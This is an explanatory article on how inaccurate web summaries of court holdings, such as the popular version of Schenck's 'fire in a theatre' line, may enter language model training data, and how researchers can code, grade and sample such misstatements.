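# How Misstated Court Holdings on the Web Become Language Model Errors, and How to Reduce Them

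## Court holdings, the web pages that describe them, and how a model learns from both

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can say about the world from text that developers collect from the web. Some of that text describes court decisions, and some of those descriptions are wrong. For example, a student essay might report that the losing side won. A law firm's marketing blog might present a narrow ruling as a general rule, and a content farm (a site that publishes large amounts of cheap text to attract search traffic) might copy the blog. Each of these pages contains a misstated holding, which is a description of a real decision that gets its outcome, rule, scope or current force wrong. A model that trains on enough such pages may repeat the error to someone with a legal problem.

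### Which parts of a decision bind

American courts follow earlier decisions, called precedents, under the doctrine of stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided". The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, explains that lower courts must strictly follow the higher courts of their own jurisdiction. A court also normally follows its own past decisions, but it can overrule one, which means declaring that the decision was wrong and is no longer law. The Supreme Court wants a "special justification", or at least strong grounds, before it overrules a constitutional precedent. Short of overruling a precedent, the Court can distinguish it on its law or facts, or limit its holding so that it does not cover the new dispute. A decision can therefore lose most of its force even if no court overrules it.

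Only a small part of a court's opinion binds later courts. That part, the holding, is what the court decided on the legal question it had to answer, given the facts before it. Judges also write examples, asides and guesses about hypothetical cases. These remarks, which the decision did not depend on, are called dicta, and they are not binding, though later courts often quote them. Judges do not mark which sentences are dicta. A rough test is whether the outcome still follows without the sentence.

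A published decision may include opinions by several judges. The majority opinion gives the court's ruling and its reasons. A judge who agrees with the result but wants to add something writes a concurrence, and one who disagrees writes a dissent. Neither makes law, and a reader who quotes a dissent as the ruling attributes to the court a view it rejected.

A summary, called the syllabus or headnote, appears above the opinions in a case. At the Supreme Court, the Reporter of Decisions writes it, and it is not part of the opinion. Wagner, a former Reporter, writes in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg believed busy judges and lawyers often have time to read nothing else. He describes two faulty headnotes by an earlier Reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis. In the first, Davis misread the scope of *Hawley v. Diller* (1900). The federal government later relied on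 that headnote in court, and the justices rejected the argument in 1906, which is why every syllabus now carries a notice that it is not the Court's opinion. In the second, for *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), Davis wrote that corporations are persons under the equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, although the opinion did not address the question. The Chief Justice had announced before argument that all the justices thought so, and Davis had checked the wording with him, but the Court had avoided deciding the point. Later decisions, including one in 1889 and one in 1978, still cited *Santa Clara* for the rule.

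That history makes it hard to sort descriptions of cases into true and false. Davis's headnote misdescribed the 1886 opinion, but the Court later made the rule good law by repeating it.

### *Schenck* and the crowded theatre

Many people know only part of *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Charles Schenck was general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia. In August 1917, with the country at war, the party's executive committee resolved to print 15,000 leaflets and mail them to men the draft boards had passed for service. The leaflets called conscription despotism and urged readers not to submit to intimidation, but proposed only peaceful measures, such as a petition for repeal. Prosecutors charged Schenck and another committee member, Elizabeth Baer, with conspiring to violate the Espionage Act by causing insubordination in the armed forces and obstructing recruiting, and with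 unlawful use of the mails. A jury found them guilty on every count. Schenck and Baer argued that they were protected by the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, affirmed the convictions. He conceded that in ordinary times the defendants would have been within their rights. But he reasoned that an act's character depends on its circumstances, and that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress may prevent. The Court held that, in wartime, leaflets meant to obstruct the draft created such a danger. Holmes also wrote that even the strictest protection of free speech would not cover a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic", but this was an illustration, not part of the holding or the facts of the case.

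In the popular version, roughly, the Supreme Court held in *Schenck* that you can't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre. This version contains three errors of different kinds.

This misstatement presents a dictum as a holding, because Schenck would still have lost if the opinion had left out the sentence about the theatre. The law professor Ronald Rotunda calls the line a dictum in the opening sentence of his article *The Right to Shout Fire in a Crowded Theatre* (2019).

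The popular sentence also changes the content by dropping "falsely". Holmes described someone who lies about a fire and causes a panic, but without "falsely" the sentence also covers a person who has seen flames. The popular sentence adds "crowded" too, which barely changes the meaning. Justice William O. Douglas used the word fifty years later, writing of a person who "falsely shouts fire in a crowded theatre". A checker that only compared wording would mark both changes alike, although only the loss of "falsely" alters the rule.

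The present-tense "can't" also wrongly implies that *Schenck* still governs. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy aims at "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to bring it about. This test replaced Holmes's. The Court expressly overruled *Whitney v. California* (1927), but the majority opinion never mentions *Schenck*. Writing that *Brandenburg* overruled *Schenck* would therefore be an overcorrection. The Constitution Annotated's official list, *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), also shows only *Whitney* as overruled by *Brandenburg*, although its compilers admit that implied overrulings leave room for disagreement.

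Falsely shouting fire in a theatre may still be punishable. Douglas, concurring in *Brandenburg*, thought the shouter could be prosecuted because speech and action are inseparable in that case. Rotunda argues that the government could constitutionally forbid the shout only in very rare circumstances. Whichever view is right, the popular sentence misstates what the Court decided in 1919.

The line is very widely quoted. In April 2019, Rotunda found over 3.3 million Google results for the phrase with "falsely" and "crowded" in it, about 9 million without "crowded", and more than 200 court decisions in the legal database Westlaw. These counts show how well known the line is but not how often it is misstated, because they include pages that repeat the error, pages that quote Holmes correctly and pages that debunk the myth.

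Individual pages often mix accurate and inaccurate statements about a case. On the legal information site FindLaw, one article credits Holmes with the crowded-theatre comparison, leaves out "falsely", and treats the shout as speech that the Constitution does not protect. Another FindLaw page has a summary "written with the help of AI" and reviewed by a lawyer; it leaves the theatre out and correctly reports that the Court later replaced the test. A classroom page titled *political speech* drops "falsely" and adds "crowded", but says that the decision is not widely applicable now. The case page for *Schenck v. United States* from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, labels a passage as the Court's holding even though it opens with words from the headnote. This does little harm because the headnote follows the opinion closely, but the same practice would have misled a reader of *Hawley*. The site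 PolicyRisk explains *Brandenburg*'s incitement standard adequately, but it gives the wrong citation for the case and reports that the justices heard no oral argument, when the official report dates the argument to 27 February 1969.

### How text becomes an answer

A model's training starts with pretraining. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, which is text mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. This process repeats over trillions of tokens and makes the model better at predicting the text, whether or not the text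 is true.

Training moves a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its text, so the frequency of a misstatement matters. Suppose the corpus completes a certain sentence about a case with the misstatement in a share *q* of instances and with the correct holding in the rest. If the model gives the misstatement probability *p*, its average penalty in training is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.6, a model that has learned this proportion and always outputs its most probable completion will give the wrong answer every time, although 40% of the statements it trained on were right.

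Real corpora are less simple, because the surrounding words carry information. "Students often believe that..." and "Holmes actually wrote..." usually introduce different claims, and a capable model can learn both. The pattern of the errors may matter as well as their number. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports from controlled experiments that internally consistent misinformation can be harder for models to filter out than errors that differ from one another. The paper cautions that this is not evidence about commercial models, and it did not study law. Still, a slogan that thousands of sites repeat in nearly the same words is closer to consistent misinformation than to varied errors.

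Pretraining produces a set of parameters. A model can reproduce some famous passages word for word, but it has no separate entry on *Schenck* that an engineer could open and correct, and no record of which page it learned something from. Measurements of what a model has learned also depend on the form of the test. In the same paper, a model with 86 million parameters, very small by current standards, reached 87.4% accuracy when choosing between paired alternatives and 52.8% when it had to generate the answer.

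Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, a stage called post-training. This teaches the model to respond to questions rather than just continue text, and it can also teach the model to hedge or to correct a well-known myth. The theatre line is famous enough that developers may have addressed it, but they probably haven't done the same for a misdescribed ruling from a state appeals court.

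Many systems also use retrieval, which means they search the web or a database when the user asks a question and add the documents they find to the model's input. If the search returns a bad summary, the model may repeat it even if it never trained on it. Correcting that error requires fixing the search rather than the training corpus.

### Four causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a model, with retrieval switched off, tells a user that *Schenck* made it illegal to shout "fire" in a theatre. One explanation is that the model is repeating misinformation from its training corpus. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such errors "imitative falsehoods". In that case, the mistake first appeared on pages that people can find and count.

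A model can also invent the same misstatement without having learned it from a bad page. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the usual training objectives would lead models to generate errors even if the training text contained none, and that errors in real training text may raise the rate. In the paper's example, three popular models answered a question about the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The models probably made up those titles rather than learning them from websites, and a model can make up a plausible holding for an obscure case in the same way.

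A model may also misstate a holding because it never learned the case or what happened to it afterwards. A model trained only on accurate pages from 1968 or earlier could still present the clear and present danger test as current law. Models often fill such gaps with something made up, so this cause overlaps with invention.

The mistake may also come from the user. If someone asks, "Since *Schenck* banned shouting fire in theatres, can my town ban it in stadiums?", a model may accept the false premise even though it would describe the case correctly if asked neutrally.

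Of these causes, only imitation traces the error to the web pages, so an investigator has to rule out the others before blaming the pages. Wording the question neutrally removes the false premise. Asking who the defendants were and what they mailed tests whether the model learned the case at all. Repeating the question helps detect invention, because made-up answers tend to vary, whereas an imitated error tends to recur in the same form, including the word "crowded". These checks can only make imitation a more likely explanation. Establishing it requires the training text, and preferably a comparison model trained without the offending pages.

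### From the page to the answer

A model makes an imitated error when a page that misstates a holding enters its training corpus, training encodes the misstatement in its parameters, and the model repeats it in an answer. The error may never reach an answer if developers discard the page, correct accounts outnumber it, or post-training suppresses the result. Researchers should study these stages in order. They must first judge whether the page misstates the holding, then count how often the misstatement and correct accounts appear in the corpus, then test whether training on such text changes what a model asserts, and then trace a finished model's error back to its source. Remedies come after that because each acts at a particular stage. Filtering and source weighting change what the model learns from, and retrieval changes the text available to it when it answers.

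No published study appears to follow a misstated holding along this whole path. Researchers have studied the steps separately, mostly with nonlegal facts. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) covers more of the path than most studies. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements and compared them with matched models trained on true ones. They tested the models with direct questions and with a card game, Guess the Capital, in which the score depends on the same facts. At a false-text dose of 1,000, the models chose the false answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the truthful controls. An error that appears almost every time a model is questioned directly may therefore have a much smaller effect on a task that relies on the same fact.

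Tian and Rizoiu found the gap in the other direction when they trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Models that had lost the posts' inflated number still asserted that people had been arrested for arson, and the misleading wording produced that assertion even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. A legal counterpart would be a model that states the *Brandenburg* test correctly when asked for current law but advises a client as if *Schenck* still governed, an error that would not show up in a quiz on holdings.

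## Deciding whether a page misstates a holding

To count misstated holdings, someone has to read each page and the opinion it describes, then decide whether the two match. Researchers call this person a coder. The coder should judge one sentence at a time, because a page can get the outcome of a case right and the rule wrong. The coder also has to distinguish what the court decided from what the law is now. The law can change after a decision, so a sentence may be right about one and wrong about the other.

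### Checking one sentence

Suppose a law firm's blog says, "In *Sprint v. Theglobe.com*, the court held that a party must describe deposition topics with painstaking specificity." The sentence concerns Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a litigant question a company under oath through a representative the company picks. The litigant must first send a notice describing the topics "with reasonable particularity". Painstaking specificity sounds like a harder test, and companies that want to avoid these depositions argue for it. Alsbrook (2024), in *Untangling Unreliable Citations*, calls the harder test a myth and traces it to this case. A coder would check the blog's sentence in six steps.

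1. Find the opinion itself. *Sprint* is a 2006 decision by David Waxse, a magistrate judge at the federal trial court in Kansas. A commercial headnote is no substitute. Alsbrook found that the phrase has become a headnote in the Westlaw database that reads as if the standard had changed, so a coder who relied on it would confirm the error.
2. Write down the legal question, the decisive facts and the outcome. Sprint was suing over patents. It asked the judge to block the deposition because the employee who made the invention had died and only its lawyers still knew the subject. The judge refused.
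3. Ask whether the outcome depended on the statement. It did not. Sprint's lawyers had not complained about the notice, and the judge could have refused their request without describing what a notice needs.
4. Check whose opinion it is. Waxse sat alone, so this step is easy here. On an appeal court, the passage may come from a concurrence or a dissent, and if no opinion won a majority there may be no agreed rule to compare the page with.
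5. Look up what later courts did. Federal judges in Iowa, South Dakota and Texas declined to apply a higher standard. Two decisions in Oregon quoted the phrase as a requirement.
6. Compare the sentence with the opinion, and then with current law.

The blog's sentence fails the first comparison because it presents a dictum as a holding. It also does badly on the second, because the text of the rule still requires only reasonable particularity. But "Some judges use the phrase 'painstaking specificity' when they explain the rule" would be accurate. A small change in wording can reverse the coder's conclusion, so the coder should copy the sentence exactly and keep the surrounding text.

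### Seven types of misstatement

The scheme below has seven codes because a single verdict of "wrong" would lump together very different mistakes. Each example concerns a real decision. Errors marked "real" circulated, and those marked "made up" were written to fit the code.

| Code | Example of the error | Correct account |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed outcome | "The court excused Sprint from the deposition." (made up) | The judge denied Sprint's request. |
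| Dissent reported as the ruling | "In *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas* (1932), the Supreme Court held that settling the law matters more than settling it right." (made up) | Justice Louis Brandeis wrote this in dissent. |
| Dictum as holding | "*Schenck* held that you can't shout 'fire' in a crowded theatre." (real) | The theatre was an illustration. |
| Rule stated too broadly | The headnote to *Hawley v. Diller* (1900) misread the decision's scope. (real) | The justices rejected an argument built on the headnote in 1906. |
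| Wrong court or jurisdiction | A footnote by Alsbrook places *Reed v. Nellcor* in the federal court in Minnesota. (real) | The federal court in Kansas decided it, as an earlier footnote in the same article has it. |
| Outdated law | "*House v. Mayo* (1945) limits the Supreme Court's power to review a refusal to let a prisoner appeal." (made up) | The Court overruled that part of *House* in *Hohn v. United States* (1998). |
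| Invented or altered quotation | In *Callahan v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2021), a party left relevant words out of a quotation it had labelled "cleaned up". (real) | A federal appeals court criticised the omission. |

Lawyers make several of these mistakes even in court filings, where the penalties are much worse than on a blog. Colorado Lawyer (2018), a bar journal, criticizes lawyers who cite reversed decisions, quote dissents without saying so, cut key text with ellipses and overstate holdings. It gives no rates, and its list doesn't show how often web pages do the same.

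The coder should compare quotations with the official report and note where the page seems to have got its text, because a page can copy its source accurately and still misquote the Court. For example, a small typographical error in a Supreme Court opinion, first printed in 1928, survived for decades in two commercial publishers' versions and several online databases, and later opinions relied on it.

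*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger scheme than this one. It sorts the errors of legal AI agents (models that search databases and work through a task in steps) into 27 classes. Nineteen of these concern the content of the law, and the rest concern how the agent plans, remembers and uses its tools. The class "citation–content misapplication" covers any real source that the agent applies or describes wrongly, so it would include dicta reported as holdings, dissents reported as rulings, and many overbroad rules. Other classes match this scheme's codes more closely. "Hierarchy error" overlaps with the code for the wrong court, and "exception omission" describes dropping "falsely" from Holmes's sentence.

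The broad class makes sense for a benchmark built on Chinese law, where most questions depend on statutes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may miss errors specific to common-law systems, such as confusing binding with persuasive authority. None of the 27 classes specifically covers a precedent that a later court has overruled. For American cases, the seven codes separate errors that *LexAgentHallu* would merge. They leave out its first class, fabricated sources, because a misstated holding must concern a real decision. A coder who finds a made-up case should count it separately.

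Zhou and colleagues also found that errors cluster. Agents that confused the rank of legal sources also mixed up mainstream and minority doctrines in the same attempt about seven times as often as expected by chance. Errors on web pages may not cluster this way, but a coder should keep checking after finding the first error and record every code that applies, which for the popular version of *Schenck* means at least two.

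### Grading the harm

The codes don't measure how much a misstatement matters. Naming the wrong court may be a slip in a footnote, or it may lead a tenant in Ohio to rely on a rule from Oregon. A separate grade from 1 to 3 can record this difference. A grade 1 error leaves the reader with the right rule, as when someone adds "crowded" to the theatre line. A grade 2 error gives the reader a rule that is wrong in some situations or has less authority than the page claims. The sentence about painstaking specificity is grade 2, because a litigant who believed it would mostly waste time on an over-detailed notice. A grade 3 error gives the reader the wrong answer in the ordinary case. For example, a prisoner who trusted the sentence about *House v. Mayo* might drop a petition that the Supreme Court can hear.

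*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses a numerical scale for the related problem of labelling how a later court treated an earlier case. It gives 5 points to a precedent that the later court invalidated, 4 to one it criticised or questioned, 3 to one it limited or distinguished, 2 to one involved in a noted conflict and 1 to one it cited neutrally. The size of an error is the difference between the predicted and correct scores, so calling an overruled case neutral is an error of 4 points, and calling a criticised case distinguished is an error of 1. This is better than treating all mistakes alike, but it counts every step on the scale as equally serious. It also grades what happened to the precedent, so it would only help with the code for outdated law.

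### Would two lawyers agree?

If two competent lawyers code the same sentences differently, a count of misstated holdings depends on who did the coding. Raw percentage agreement is a poor check, because coders who rarely mark a sentence as misstated will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label.

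Suppose two lawyers code 100 statements as misstated or accurate. They agree that 20 are misstated and 65 are accurate, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.85. The first lawyer alone calls another 10 misstated, and the second alone calls another 5 misstated. In total, the first calls 30% of the statements misstated and the second 25%, so by chance they would both say "misstated" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and both say "accurate" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time. Their expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.60, and κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. This means the lawyers achieved a little under two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. The estimate is rough because there are only 100 statements, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.80.

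The correction matters most when errors are rare. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, three legal experts agreed on 91% of the items in the marking checklists and 95% of the automated judge's decisions. The paper reports agreement only as percentages. If two coders each flagged 5% of items at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, and an observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of about 0.05. There is no reason to think the experts did this, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

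Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each of the seven codes, since coders may agree often on reversed outcomes but rarely on overbroad rules. Weighted kappa suits the severity grades because it counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2. A third lawyer can then settle the disputed statements, but researchers should keep the original disagreements in the data.

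Some disagreements about how a court treated an earlier case have no single right answer. The law librarian Paul Hellyer compiled 357 pairs of cases in which the later decision cites the earlier one. When Demir and Canbaz reused the set, they dropped the pairs that Hellyer had marked as open to reasonable disagreement, which left 329. Of the 239 remaining pairs for which they had the full text, 46 still had more than one acceptable label. Even when the answer key has only one label, that label can be debatable. A bankruptcy court complained that the rule of *In re Matthews* (1984) led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The answer key listed only "not followed", so a model's answer of "criticised or questioned" counted as an error, although Demir and Canbaz consider both answers defensible. A scheme for judging web pages therefore needs a third verdict, "arguable",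 or it will count honest differences of interpretation as misinformation.

### When courts repeat the error

A later court can turn a misstated holding into law. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), Davis wrote in the headnote that the equal protection clause protects corporations, but the railroad won because a state board had taxed fences it had no power to assess. In *Gulf, Colorado & Santa Fe Railway v. Ellis* (1897), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law for treating railroads unequally and cited *Santa Clara* for the proposition that corporations are persons. The railway could win on that ground only if the clause protected corporations, so the proposition was part of a holding by 1897 at the latest.

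A coder can handle this by judging history and current law separately. "The Court held in *Santa Clara* that corporations are persons" still misstates the holding, but "Corporations are persons under the equal protection clause" is correct, even if a page cites *Santa Clara* for it, although the citation deserves a grade 1 note. The same approach works for Brandeis's line from *Burnet*, which he wrote in dissent and which lawyers now treat as settled doctrine.

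The Kansas deposition standard has been repeated often but has not reached this point. Waxse took the phrase "painstaking specificity" from *Prokosch v. Catalina Lighting* (2000), in which a federal judge in Minnesota scolded a lighting company for sending an unprepared witness. According to Alsbrook, the Minnesota judge was describing the duties that the rule places on both sides, and Waxse was the first to use the words in a way that lawyers could cite as an extra burden on the party asking for the deposition. In April 2023, a magistrate judge in California wrote that many courts in the circuit had adopted the "painstaking specificity standard", and cited four decisions. Alsbrook found that one treated the standard as changed, two used the phrase while describing the ordinary rule, and one did not discuss Rule 30(b)(6).

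These are all trial court decisions, which do not bind other judges. They can't amend a federal rule, no matter how many of them repeat the phrase, and Alsbrook cites no appeals court that has adopted the harder test. The importance of a repeated error depends on which court repeats it and whether that court's decision relies on it. A page is wrong if it reports the test as settled law rather than as a point on which trial judges are split.

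In practice, courts rarely invoke the distinction between holding and dictum. Devins and Klein (2017), in *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, report from their earlier research that federal appeals courts and state courts meaningfully invoke it in about one case in 4,000, and federal trial courts in about one in 2,000. Lower courts usually follow what the higher court wrote. A dictum from the Supreme Court may therefore predict the next decision quite well, which is a reason to give many dictum errors a low severity grade, but not to drop the code. Because courts so rarely invoke the distinction, a coder can't wait for a later court to point out that a sentence was dictum.

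Sometimes the opinion itself contains the mistake. Appeals judges with heavy caseloads occasionally draft carelessly and misstate a legal standard in a passage that is central to their reasoning and contradicts earlier decisions. A web page that copies the passage describes the decision accurately but may still mislead readers about the law. Lawyers have no settled way of dealing with such passages. In a nationwide survey of practising lawyers, a substantial minority felt no ethical duty to point out a plainly mistaken statement of this kind to a judge, and even more thought that lower courts should not follow it. On many questions, the answers did not differ significantly from an even split. A coder should mark the page as an accurate account of the decision but an arguable statement of current law.

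Congress can also make a decision obsolete without a court overruling it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the deadline for challenging discriminatory pay ran from the employer's original pay decision. In 2009, Congress changed the law so that each affected pay cheque starts a new period. Courts sometimes keep using a decision that Congress has overridden, and legal scholars call such a decision a shadow precedent. In *After the Override* (2017), Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss found that citations to a decision fall much less after Congress overrides it than after the Court overrules it. A page that presents *Ledbetter*'s deadline as current law gets the outdated-law code, even though a search for an overruling case would find nothing.

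### How far to trust a citator

Most lawyers check later treatment with a citator, a service that lists how later decisions treated a case. The three main American ones, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, are less reliable than advertised. Hellyer compared them on his 357 pairs, each labelled as negative treatment by at least one service. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports that all three agreed there was negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%, and agreed on its type in about 11%. Hellyer also read the opinions and found that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

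The Supreme Court had overruled four cases in the sample. Every service mislabelled at least one of those overrulings, and one mislabelled three. LLRX adds that one wrong label can affect how the service treats related citations.

These rates do not apply to citations in general, because Hellyer started from pairs that at least one service had already flagged. The sample therefore leaves out the easy neutral citations and any negative treatment that all three services missed. The results date from 2018, and the services may have improved since. Explicit language is also easier to catch. In NJLLA's *Three citators*, a small test by New Jersey law librarians, Shepard's flagged 29 of 30 cases that a later court had explicitly disapproved. A coder should probably trust a citator to find most explicit overrulings but not treat a clean result as proof that a case is still good law.

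A University of San Diego research guide tells students to check which point of law a warning flag concerns, because a decision can stop being good law on one point and remain good law on the others. For example, *Hohn* overruled only part of *House v. Mayo*.

On the published evidence, language models are not yet an obvious replacement. Demir and Canbaz asked four 2025 models to label the treatment in the 239 pairs from Hellyer's set. The highest scores were 79.1% with five broad labels (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 67.7% with the detailed labels (GPT-5-mini). But 156 of the pairs had "limited or distinguished" as an acceptable broad label, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65.3%. Gemini missed 9 of the 30 invalidated precedents. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini recognised only two of the six direct overrulings. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models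 were given short excerpts or whole opinions, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Models have improved a lot since then, and current ones might do much better.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can find the later case, because the models received that case and only had to label it. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) uses *Hohn* and *House* as an example, and one of its tests has the same limitation because the model gets the text of the overruling decision and has to name the case it overruled. A coder with a web page about *House v. Mayo* starts from the old case and has to find out whether a later decision such as *Hohn* overruled it.

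## Counting misstated holdings on the web and in training data

A coder can estimate how common misstated holdings are by judging a random sample of sentences that describe holdings. The rate on the web will differ from the rate in a pretraining corpus because developers discard most of the text they collect. No one seems to have measured either rate for court holdings yet, but methods for doing so exist, mostly in medicine and in studies of the web as a whole.

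### Who writes the pages

Essay sites publish coursework, model answers and case briefs, which are short summaries of a decision's facts, legal question and ruling. Students write many of these documents, and some sites use them to advertise an essay-writing service. A student may work from another student's summary without reading the opinion, and the case-brief format calls for a one-sentence rule even when the judges qualified the rule they stated. After an essay is graded, nobody has much reason to correct it if a later court overrules the case.

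Students can do better with faculty supervision and a university library's legal sources. Law students who had both wrote most of the 154 Wikipedia articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions described in *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers thought the articles unlikely to mislead a lawyer.

Law firms use search-driven blogs to bring in clients, and people outside the firm often write them. Slaw's *Ghostwriting of Law Firm Blogs* (2014) reports that a web company was offering Canadian firms new websites and blog posts to fill them, and that such ghostwriters are often not lawyers. The company also "re-rented" websites with their content, so one post could appear under several firms' names. In the United States, the ABA Journal found freelancers and companies selling posts to lawyers, and heard that law school career offices had advertised such work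 to students.

A writer whose job is to attract searches has little reason to read a court opinion carefully. ABA Journal's *Bad Blogs?* describes 15 local blogs that FindLaw, then part of Thomson Reuters, launched to promote lawyers who paid for listings. The posts retold local accident reports and linked legal keywords to FindLaw's directory. One writer, who was not a lawyer, confused civil and criminal terms in a post on the Philadelphia blog.

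Content farms cover whatever people search for, including law. Their writers, human or AI, often reword pages that already rank well, so they repeat the mistakes on those pages and can add new ones. For example, a writer who rephrases Holmes's line about shouting fire in a theatre to avoid copying it may well drop the word "falsely".

The categories overlap, because a law firm can buy its posts from a content farm. A coder can settle most doubtful cases by asking whether the site sells essays, legal services or advertising space.

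### What the LexBlog estimate measures

In July 2022, LexBlog, an American company that sells blogging services to lawyers, published *90% of Legal Blogs Produced By Small Law Firms May Be Spam*, which estimated that over 75% of small firms' blogs, and perhaps even 90%, are spam. The estimate came from the company's library sciences intern, who was working on an archive of legal blogs and had surveyed nearly 20% of the country. Kevin O'Keefe, LexBlog's founder, doesn't explain how the intern found the blogs or decided which were spam. LexBlog also competes with the marketing agencies whose work it criticised.

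Even a careful version of this survey would not measure accuracy. O'Keefe defines a spam blog as one that a firm uses to climb the search rankings and link to its other sites, and his main complaint is that marketing companies write the posts. Ghostwriters and lawyers can both summarise a case correctly or get it wrong. O'Keefe and others also told the ABA Journal that they didn't know how common ghostwriting was. Still, the estimate gives researchers reason to expect many firms' posts to share an author, which affects how they should sample.

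### Error rates from law and medicine

There is no known measurement of how often any of these sites misdescribe cases. The closest legal research is about search results. *Does Googling Justice Work?* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2023) audited what Google shows people who look for legal help, and found low-quality information and pages from the wrong jurisdiction. In 2020, IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, cited Hagan's view that such searches lead more often than not to sites that don't apply to the person searching. These findings don't measure misstated holdings, since even an accurate description of an Ohio ruling is a bad result for a tenant in Oregon. ProPublica checked several dozen Supreme Court cases from 2011 to 2015 and found seven errors in the opinions, but they were errors of fact, such as wrong figures for voter registration.

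The best-studied equivalent is in medicine, where researchers check whether the paper cited for a claim in a journal article supports it, much as a coder checks a blog post against an opinion. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They found errors in 16.9% of quotations (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%). In 8.0% of quotations the error was major, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

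Error rates vary so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Part of the variation comes from the choice of denominator. In many of the studies, researchers divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose researchers check 300 references, which the articles quote 498 times, and find 75 errors. The error rate is 25% if they divide by references and 15% if they divide by quotations.

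Counting errors per quotation substantially lowers the measured error rate. Jergas and Baethge's *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015) put the rate at 25.4%. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) recalculated 15 studies per quotation and got 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas reanalyzed the 28 studies from their review, estimating the number of quotations where it was missing, the rate fell to 17.0%. A survey of legal pages should therefore count statements about holdings rather than pages, because a page that describes ten cases has ten chances to get one wrong.

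Some of the medical errors have close legal counterparts. In one of Mogull's examples, an article reported that researchers had found no link between blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) and cancer, but the cited study had looked only at breast cancer. Under the coding scheme for holdings, this would be a rule stated too broadly. Mogull classes the error as minor, but a lawyer might consider it more serious.

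These rates come from journals, most of them peer-reviewed, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of advertisements and the web. Law firm blogs aren't peer-reviewed, so their error rate could be much higher, though it could also be lower if most posts stick to simple points about well-known cases. About 15% is a reasonable figure for planning a survey, but nobody should quote it as the error rate for legal blogs.

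### Drawing a sample

A survey needs a list of pages to sample from. Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web, publishes an index of every page in each crawl. Many developers build their corpora from its text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues used this index in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) to estimate how many pages contain AI-written text. They sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, a score that rises when well-linked sites link to a domain. They then sampled up to 20,000 domains from each crawl, including every domain in the small top group, and chose pages at random within each domain.

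The same design can work for holdings, with source type in place of PageRank:

1. Take a large random batch of domains from the index and sort them into essay sites, law firm blogs, content farms and everything else. A topic classifier such as WebOrganizer, which has a category for crime and law, can narrow the batch beforehand.
2. Draw domains at random within each type, then pages within each domain, then one statement per page about what a case held. Record the chance of selection at each stage. Multiplying these chances gives the weight that each statement needs in the final estimate.
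3. Sort the statements by the prominence of the case, and draw more from any group that turns out too small.

Prominence matters because famous cases attract both slogans and corrections, while an obscure ruling may have a single blog post that nobody contradicts. *Schenck* is among the most prominent cases, *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* is perhaps in the middle, and *Sprint v. Theglobe.com* is near the bottom. Whether a case has a Wikipedia article is a crude but convenient test of prominence. Thompson and colleagues found articles on 3,315 US Supreme Court decisions in September 2021. Only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions had one when their experiment began in early 2019.

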